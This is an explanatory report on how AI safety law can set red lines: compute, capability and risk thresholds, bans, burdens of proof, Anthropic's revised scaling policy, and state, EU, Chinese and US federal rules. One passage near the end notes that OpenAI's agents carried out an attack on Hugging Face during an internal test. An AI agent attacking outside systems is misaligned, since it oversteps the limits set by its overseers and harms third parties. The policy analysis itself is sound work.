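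The recommendations also include a margin of safety. For a downloadable model, they suggest a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. Some thresholds would be set without counting a model's refusals, which users can often get around or train away. But the recommendations advise against a threshold so low that any detectable uplift crosses it, because developers would then have a reason to measure badly, since a careful test is more likely to find a small effect.

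People care about a model's abilities because of the harm that might follow, and a risk threshold states the tolerable harm directly. Koessler and colleagues (2024) made the main argument for this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A company that sets its threshold at "significant" help has already decided how much danger to accept, but it has not told anyone the amount. A regulator could instead name the amount and work backwards, using

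extra attacks a year = attempts a year × increase in each attempt's chance of success

A capability threshold can be based on how much risk society will accept. If society will accept one extra successful attack in 10,000 years and expects ten attempts a year, a model may add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the chance that an attempt succeeds.

The permitted increase depends on the expected number of attempts, which is difficult to estimate. If one expert expects a single attempt a year and another expects 100, the permitted increase is 1 in 10,000 under the first estimate and 1 in a million under the second. No laboratory trial could measure either. The Berkeley recommendations warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a broad range rather than a line. Koessler and colleagues accepted this problem and recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds,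 and for now base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

A developer can also make its risk look small by narrowing its analysis. An estimate that covers one kind of attack over six months will be lower than one that covers every kind of attack over five years. The Berkeley recommendations, following Koessler and colleagues, would therefore make the limit stricter when the analysis covers fewer dangers or a shorter period.

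### Bans and caps

People who want a flat ban distrust measuring and estimating altogether. A company with billions of dollars at stake will argue about every number in a safety case, and it employs most of the people who understand the numbers. A ban gives the company much less to argue about. The case for a ban is strongest for systems that nobody could test safely.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Like Russell's proposal, the ban carries a burden of proof, but a single company could not meet it with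 a convincing case about its own model, because there would have to be broad agreement across the field.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It is likely to struggle in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Some employees of AI companies support it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". For anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe above 50%, the decision rule makes going ahead worthwhile only if the benefit of success is greater than the harm of extinction.

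A ban on superintelligence is harder to apply than it sounds. The bill would prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes the first category differently, as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Deciding whether a system meets that description requires tests and experts. The ban would therefore have many of the problems of a capability threshold, with the added problem that nobody has yet tested a system that clearly exceeds the limit.

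A compute cap avoids this because it bans a quantity. *Taking control* would forbid training above 10^24 operations everywhere except in one international laboratory. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that uses the same figure. The treaty would require monitoring of training runs of 10^22 operations or more, and supervision of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. At typical efficiency, 16 of these chips would take about five years of continuous use to reach the cap.

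The cap has to keep falling to have the same effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that after a little over four years, a developer could use 10^24 operations to match a model trained today with 8 × 10^25. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. This is consistent, but it removes some of the cap's appeal, because officials would have to judge which mathematical ideas are too useful to publish, and the restriction would apply to people who don't work with data centres.

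### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a compute cap a rule and a duty to take reasonable care a standard. Louis Kaplow, an American legal scholar, explained in 1992 that the two differ in when the law's content is decided. Legislators decide in advance what a speed limit forbids, while a court decides afterwards what counted as "reasonable" driving.

Montana tried the second approach in the late 1990s, when it had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required drivers only to be "reasonable and prudent". A highway patrol officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour but offered no opinion about what speed would have been reasonable. In 1998 the state's supreme court threw out his conviction because drivers could not tell what the law required of them. The legislature restored a numerical limit the next year.

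Numerical limits can be too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. A speed limit of 75 miles an hour stops a careful driver from going faster on an empty road but allows a reckless one to drive at 74 in fog. Similarly, a compute threshold covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Kaplow argued that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they are most useful when the same situation comes up often. Millions of people drive on the same roads, but only a few companies train the largest models, and each new model differs from the last. This is a reason to prefer a standard for AI, if the regulator has enough expertise to apply one.

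An outcome-based prohibition resembles a bright line in allowing no exceptions, but applying it can still require judgement. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture in all circumstances, including war. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether British interrogators in Northern Ireland had tortured prisoners, using methods that included hooding and sleep deprivation. It ruled that the treatment was inhuman and degrading, which the convention also forbids, but was not torture. A court would face the same kind of question if it had to decide whether a chatbot had "enabled" someone to make a weapon.

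When developers bear the burden of proof, unclear cases are decided against them, but they still don't know in advance which cases are unclear. That uncertainty is tolerable when the worst result is that a regulator refuses a licence. The Sanders and Casar bill, however, would allow up to 20 years in prison for some violations, and in an American criminal trial the government would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system was a superintelligence. A ban with severe criminal penalties could therefore put the burden back on the government. A vague prohibition is better suited to licensing, with prison reserved for violations that are easy to prove, such as training without a licence.

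### One model under five laws

Suppose the company in the biological example trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations. The version it wants to release gives novices little help. But when the company's red team retrained a copy, at a tiny fraction of the original cost, the copy became considerably more helpful to a weapon-maker. The company's obligations depend on which law applies.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The company would have to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It would not need the Commission's approval before release. The company could argue that its model is an exception, but it would have the burden of proof, and the red team's result would make that argument difficult. The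 company's assessment should address retraining, but most people who retrain the model would not take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute, which is about 2.7 × 10^25 operations for this model.

At a threshold of 10^26 operations, the company would have no duties, because its model is 20% below the threshold. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a US Senate bill from 2025 that uses this figure. The bill would require developers to submit models above the threshold to the Department of Energy for testing, and would fine those that don't comply at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, according to the tracking site CongressDocket, but Congress would have to approve it. A developer planning a run of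 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have an incentive to make it slightly smaller to avoid the testing.

Under a capability threshold for novices, the result depends on which version the evaluators test. If they test only the model as released, it falls below the threshold and the company can use ordinary safeguards. The Berkeley recommendations call for testing the retrained copy too, especially if customers can retrain or download the model. That copy might cross the threshold. The company could respond by keeping the model on its own computers and not letting customers retrain it. If it had planned to offer the model as a free download, it would have no comparable safeguard to add.

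Under an outcome-based prohibition that requires proof of compliance, the company would have to convince a regulator before release. The small effect on novices would help its case, though the regulator would look at the upper end of the confidence interval and ask about the retrained copy. For a hosted chatbot, the company could respond with evidence about its security, which a regulator with a moderate standard of proof might accept. For a free download, the company's own red-team result would be strong evidence against it, and would probably be enough for a refusal even if the government carried the burden of proof.

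The ban on superintelligence would apply to this model only if someone could show that it was close to human level in every area, but the pause in the same bill would apply regardless. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems above 10^25 operations and would last until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Until then, nobody could modify or fine-tune a covered model, or release one that was not already on the market, however good the evidence for it. On that description, the company could not retrain its model to fix the weakness that its red team found, so the drafters would probably need an exception for safety work. Under a cap of 10^24, the training run itself would have been illegal.

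| Approach | What triggers it | Who carries the burden | When the evidence is unclear | How a developer could game it | As algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | Seldom arises, apart from disputes about counting | Stop just below the line, or shift work to after training | Misses more and more capable models unless officials lower it |
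| Capability threshold | Results of tests | Depends on whether doubt counts as crossing | Safeguards as a precaution, or none | Test half-heartedly, or define the ability narrowly | Still applies, but models outgrow the tests |
| Risk threshold | An estimate of probability and severity | Usually the developer, which supplies the estimate | The range may lie on both sides of the limit | Choose favourable assumptions, or leave dangers out | Still applies, but needs new estimates |
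| Outcome-based prohibition with proof | A request to release a model | The developer | No release | Write a persuasive case that omits a route to harm | Still applies, but old evidence expires |
| Ban on superintelligence | A finding that a system surpasses people | The government, if it prosecutes | The developer probably escapes conviction | Keep each system just short of the definition | Still applies, and more systems approach it |
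| Compute cap | Operations used in training | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | Seldom arises, apart from disputes about counting | Hide the run, or split it into parts | Permits more and more capable models unless officials lower it |

The two rows about compute are nearly identical, but covering a harmless model by mistake does far more damage under a cap than under a threshold. The threshold makes the developer do some unnecessary testing, while the cap eliminates the model's entire benefit.

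### When a model reaches the threshold

The value of a threshold depends on what a developer must do when a model crosses it. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting, as long as one could assess whether a model had crossed them.

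At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU also said they intended to define thresholds before the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025. That meeting produced none, so the companies were left to set their own. The Berkeley recommendations cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues (2024) in which almost 97% of AI experts thought an immediate halt at a threshold was technically feasible. But the survey could not show whether a company would choose to halt while its competitors carried on.

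Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable, and most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if it had to. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses.

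In its policy document, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one careful company stops, it loses its ability to do safety research and less careful companies set the pace. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's other reasons bear more directly on thresholds. It had expected models to cross its capability levels at recognisable moments, which it could then use to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead it found the levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported left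 the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Because Anthropic was itself unsure about the risk, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to stop.

It also doubted that it could meet its future obligations alone. The old policy might eventually have required protection against theft by the most capable governments, and RAND, an American research organisation, has called that level of security "currently not possible".

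Williams and Freund report another justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a fair criticism of any threshold a company applies to itself.

The new policy lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds. It separately lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, including stronger security against theft by states. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to promise a high level of protection that it might lower if competitors did less, and now promises a lower level that it will raise if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also publishes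 safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

A less noticeable change concerns the burden of proof. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 drops that threshold and the commitment tied to it. It recommends that all developers provide a "strong argument" at a more advanced level of ability, but does not bind Anthropic to do so alone. The policy moved away from affirmative safety just as models were beginning to approach the old threshold.

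Critics mostly complained about trust. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for giving a different impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy recalled Anthropic employees saying "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any developer worthless.

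The written record supports Karnofsky on one point, that the pledge was never unconditional. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards in response to competitors. The 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version allowed it whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, which is common in a race. Still, few people read footnotes, and if employees were describing the policy as binding, the critics had good reason to be surprised.

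Williams and Freund initially viewed the change negatively but became more favorable, because they had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. They still see a loss, because everyone would understand that a company that stopped work thought the danger was serious, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

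The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none of the companies took meaningful steps to back up those promises. That is unfair to OpenAI, which paused some of its internal work on Astra in August 2026, although the company itself decided what to pause, when to pause it and when to start again.

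Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge is also an argument for a law. If every developer had to stop at the same point, a careful company would not fall behind by stopping, at least in the countries where the law applied. Williams and Freund say that by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. But a government using the same capability thresholds and tests would be just as unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the law would still need a rule for ambiguous results, such as a burden of proof.

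### Using several limits together

Although their supporters disagree, these approaches can be combined, because each can do a different job. A compute threshold can determine which developers have to submit a safety case. The prohibited outcome is what the case must rule out, capability tests provide part of the evidence, and a risk threshold sets how convincing the case must be. A compute cap could then stop all developers at the point where nobody believes any safety case would be good enough.

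*Taking control* proposes a "danger threshold" somewhere below its cap. Developers could do as they liked below the threshold, but between the threshold and the cap they would have to give a regulator affirmative evidence that the risks were acceptable. One of its examples is evidence that jailbreaking the model would cost more than $100,000, which is a more useful measure against determined attackers than a count of refusals.

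The American bill would introduce similar measures in stages. It begins with a pause above 10^25 operations and would later require federal approval before developers could deploy advanced systems. Casar says it would also halt particular abilities, including the capacity to develop biochemical weapons, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The approval stage would be close to what Russell wants if the new department asked developers to show that their models lacked those abilities, but the burden of proof would fall on the government again if the department only ran its own tests and approved whatever passed.

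Compute is a better basis for choosing whom to examine than for choosing what to forbid, because examining a harmless model costs relatively little. At $2 per chip-hour, the company's training run cost about $110 million, so a $5 million safety case would add less than 5%. For a smaller run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $14 million on the same chips, the same safety case would add more than a third. A regulator who lowered the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would gradually bring in developers who could not easily afford a full safety case, and would need to accept a shorter one from them.

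A combined law would also need a second way to cover dangerous models that used little compute. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations based on other criteria, including its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, and whether it reaches at least 10,000 business users. Popularity is a poor guide to biological danger, though, since a design tool with 50 specialist users could be more dangerous than a chatbot with millions. Designation based on tested abilities would be better, but someone would first have to decide to test a model that no automatic rule had brought to the regulator's attention.

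Regulators can use a different mixture for each danger. The Berkeley recommendations suggest drawing a bright line earlier for biological and similar weapons than for cyberattacks, because a software company can often release a fix in days, while new physical defences against a pathogen take longer and cost more. They also suggest setting the threshold for self-replication several steps before a model actually copies itself. A developer would then have to stop while its model still failed at some part of the task. Evidence of that failure is easier to trust than a promise that a model able to copy itself won't do so.

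## Which laws already prohibit outcomes or demand proof?

No law in force requires a company to prove, before it releases a model, that the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. But several governments have adopted parts of such a rule. The European Union forbids some uses of AI outright and expects developers of the most powerful models to justify the risks they take. China tests chatbots, mainly for political and social content, before companies can offer them to the public. California came nearest to the full proposal with a bill in 2024, but the demand for proof was removed before the governor vetoed it.

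### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, in February 2024. An early version would have required the developer of a very large model to decide, before training it, whether the developer could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer would have had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The developer would also have had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes people might make to the model after training.

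The bill defined a hazardous capability by the harm it could enable, such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, which gave the rule a baseline for measuring uplift. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others likely to perform as well on common benchmarks, so it might have covered the company in the biological example, whose model was trained with slightly fewer operations.

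A company that could not make the determination could still train its model if it protected the model from theft, could shut it down completely and followed a written safety protocol. It then had to test the finished model and add safeguards if the tests did not rule out a hazardous capability. It could not release the model while there was an unreasonable risk that someone would use it to cause one of the listed harms. A developer could thus argue either that its model lacked the hazardous capability or that its safeguards were sufficient, as in a safety case.

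Russell wants regulators to judge the evidence. Under SB 1047, developers would have judged their own evidence and certified the result to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury. They would not have needed the agency's approval, so if officials disagreed, the attorney general would have had to win in court.

### How the demand for proof disappeared

Legislators weakened the requirement in stages. By April 2024, the California Legislature's renamed bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would "authorize" developers to make the determination instead of requiring them to consider it. The bill called the result a "limited duty exemption". A developer that did not want to argue that its model was harmless could accept the other duties. Legislators later replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance",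 which under the bill's definition did not mean full or practical certainty. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then proposed eliminating the exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028. In August, legislators changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported.

Reasonable assurance depends on the evidence about the model, while reasonable care depends on how the developer behaved. Suppose the company's biologists still disagree about a handful of answers. Under the February wording, the company could hardly rule out that its model was hazardous. Under the August wording, it could release the model if it had tested as thoroughly as a careful developer would and the remaining risk was not unreasonable. Anyone who thought otherwise would have had to prove it. The August amendments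 also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* from the bill's supporters. The final bill dropped the demand for proof but still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

Anthropic made much of the case for the change. In a July 2024 letter, it offered to support the bill if legislators moved from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement to a deterrence model". In a second letter, in August, Anthropic (2024) called the earlier approach "too rigid, given the nascent state of AI technology". Nobody yet knew which tests and safeguards worked, so the state might have forced companies to follow methods that soon proved useless. Holding companies responsible for harm would instead give them a reason to find better methods. Anthropic was right that the science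 was immature, but deterrence is weak against catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer anyway.

Developers that publish their models also objected that they would have had to account for changes made by strangers they could not control. Some opponents exaggerated how much proof the bill demanded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists the confidence threshold for safety among the provisions they misdescribed.

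The February version would probably have been less drastic than a ban on releasing models without proof. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons, so it could not have made the positive determination. But unless an unreasonable risk remained, the bill would still have let Anthropic release the model with safeguards, which is roughly what it did voluntarily. A developer with a very large but harmless model could also have used the exemption to avoid the other duties.

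Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He complained that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not object to acting before harm occurred, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

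### Three states that require disclosure

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires any company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It does not bar any model from the market. The law defines a catastrophic risk by outcome, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do so, listed in the law, is by giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

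SB 53 requires the companies it covers to follow their published frameworks, so a voluntary red line can become partly enforceable. If a company's framework promises not to release a model with a certain ability, releasing one violates the law. But the company may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

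In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, the RAISE Act, which prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required safeguards before deployment and an annual independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

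Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed both the bar on deployment and the audit from the final text. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson called the original duties "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. A company whose evidence is inconclusive could have broken the original act by releasing its model, but under the amended act it can release the model and publish a summary of its assessment.

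Illinois restored the audit requirement but not the prohibition. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor. According to the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

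| Law | What it forbids | What a large developer must show before release | What happens if it does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and breaking its own framework | A published summary of its risk assessment | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
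| Illinois' SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same, and from 2028 going without an annual audit | Much the same, because the audit follows the calendar and not releases | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift towards making companies demonstrate that their safety processes work as intended. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the audits "safety audits of frontier AI models", which is misleading because the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and its own framework. In the biological example, an auditor could check whether the company asked all the questions it had promised to ask, but would not have to decide whether the disputed answers could help a weapon-maker. A company that followed a weak framework could therefore pass. However, an auditor with access to internal records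 could check claims that outsiders have so far had to take on trust, such as whether a company adopted the security controls in its policy.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. New York's original act would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

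### The European Union's two mechanisms

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits practices including social scoring, emotion recognition at work, using AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm, and indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. These bans have applied since February 2025. A company does not have to show in advance that it complies, but it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a violation.

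On December 2, 2026, the EU added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans cover systems built for that purpose and general systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such use. The rule for general systems resembles a behavioural red line, because the company has to build a system that resists users' requests for this material. If an authority challenges the company, its precautions matter as well as its intentions.

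For intimate images, the prohibited output is itself the harm, so drafters avoid a problem they face with weapons, where a model's answers still have to be turned into a working weapon. Testing can still be difficult, because a tester who got a model to produce child sexual abuse material would often be committing a crime. Developers may therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, as they do with biology.

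The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A provider that does not follow the Code must still demonstrate another adequate way of complying.

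Under Measure 4.1, a provider must describe and justify how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For most risks, the provider sets measurable tiers based mainly on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then compares the model with the tiers, adds a safety margin for uncertainty about the tests and safeguards, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

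If the provider finds a risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before going further, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model. The provider must also give the European Commission's AI Office a report that comes close to a safety case, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid.

Suppose the company in the biological example set one of its tiers at a doubling of a novice's chance of success. If its trial produced the same results as the one by Hong and colleagues, its best estimate would be a 42% increase, which is below the tier, but it could not rule out an increase of 162%. A margin wide enough to cover this uncertainty would put the model in the higher tier, and the company would have to justify its release on the strength of its safeguards. A company that set the tier at a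 tripling could stay below it with the same evidence. The Code requires a provider to justify its decision but lets it propose the standard of proof.

The provider still doesn't need permission to release the model. But the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or order the provider to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

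These powers give the Code much more force than the American state laws have, but a recall cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. For a downloadable model, the Commission would therefore have to question the provider's reasoning before release, when it has no automatic power of approval.

### China's test of prohibited content

China already requires evidence about a model's output before a public launch. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid content that, among other things, incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is obscene. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules do not cover models that a company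 uses only for research or internal work.

In February 2024, a national standards committee published a technical document explaining how to conduct the assessment. It became the basis for a national standard in 2025. The document divides the dangers into 31 kinds, from threats to state power to the theft of trade secrets. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them. It then draws at least 1,000 of the questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. People check a sample of the answers, and the company also checks samples with keyword searches and classifiers.

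The document also requires the company to test the model on at least 300 questions drawn from a list of questions it should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample of questions that it should answer, some of them about Chinese politics, history and culture. Without this limit, a developer could pass with a chatbot that refused nearly everything. The company must also check its training data, and may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful.

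Local officials test the model themselves before registration by asking it questions. A company whose model fails cannot launch the service, so the burden of proof is on the company. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, which shows that a government can require tests before release without stopping the industry.

The standard of proof is low, however. A model can pass even if it answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass about 98% of the time, but someone who made 23 independent attempts would have an even chance of getting a forbidden answer. This standard may be tolerable for a regulator that can order companies to correct mistakes and punish users, but it would be far too weak for a rule against helping with biological weapons, where one serious failure might be enough to cause the harm.

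China's tests are also easier to design because the forbidden outcome is the text itself, so an official can judge an answer by reading it, without estimating what a reader could do with it in a laboratory. But categories such as endangering national security can cover legitimate criticism of the government, and companies have a strong reason to censor more than the rules require. Requiring proof of compliance is only as desirable as the prohibition it enforces. Most supporters of AI red lines would require proof only for outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, which avoids giving officials the same power over political speech.

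### The White House accord

No US federal law requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

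On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The Western Journal, a conservative news site, quotes the accord at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

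One promise resembles Russell's red line on breaking into other systems. The companies agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". They did not agree to withhold a model if they could not show this, and the accord sets no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also names no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who checks the controls it designed. The signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into law might eventually make sense.

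At a meeting on December 3, the administration added deadlines. The companies are to hire their external auditors by the end of December and adopt minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. They must also publish a timetable for technical controls on cybersecurity and biosecurity. The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, but missing one does not break any law.

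### Bills that would make release depend on evaluation

Congress is considering stronger measures. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Several later proposals would require some form of evaluation before release.

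Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before releasing them or deploying substantially modified versions. The agency would look for abilities that could assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. It would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

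That default repeats a weakness of the 1938 American drug law. Sixty days is also a short time to gather biological evidence. If the NSA ran an eight-week laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, it would have four days left to recruit participants and analyse the results.

On December 3 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing system that would require developers to get approval for each advanced model. The paper compares it with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

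Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before public release. This would fill a gap exposed by the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but the bill would apparently not have covered the attack. It would cover only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

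Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline for a National AI Charter Act comes closest to affirmative safety. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government testing facilities and get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It would also stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. The outline does not define an "AI company", and Jayapal has not introduced it as a bill.

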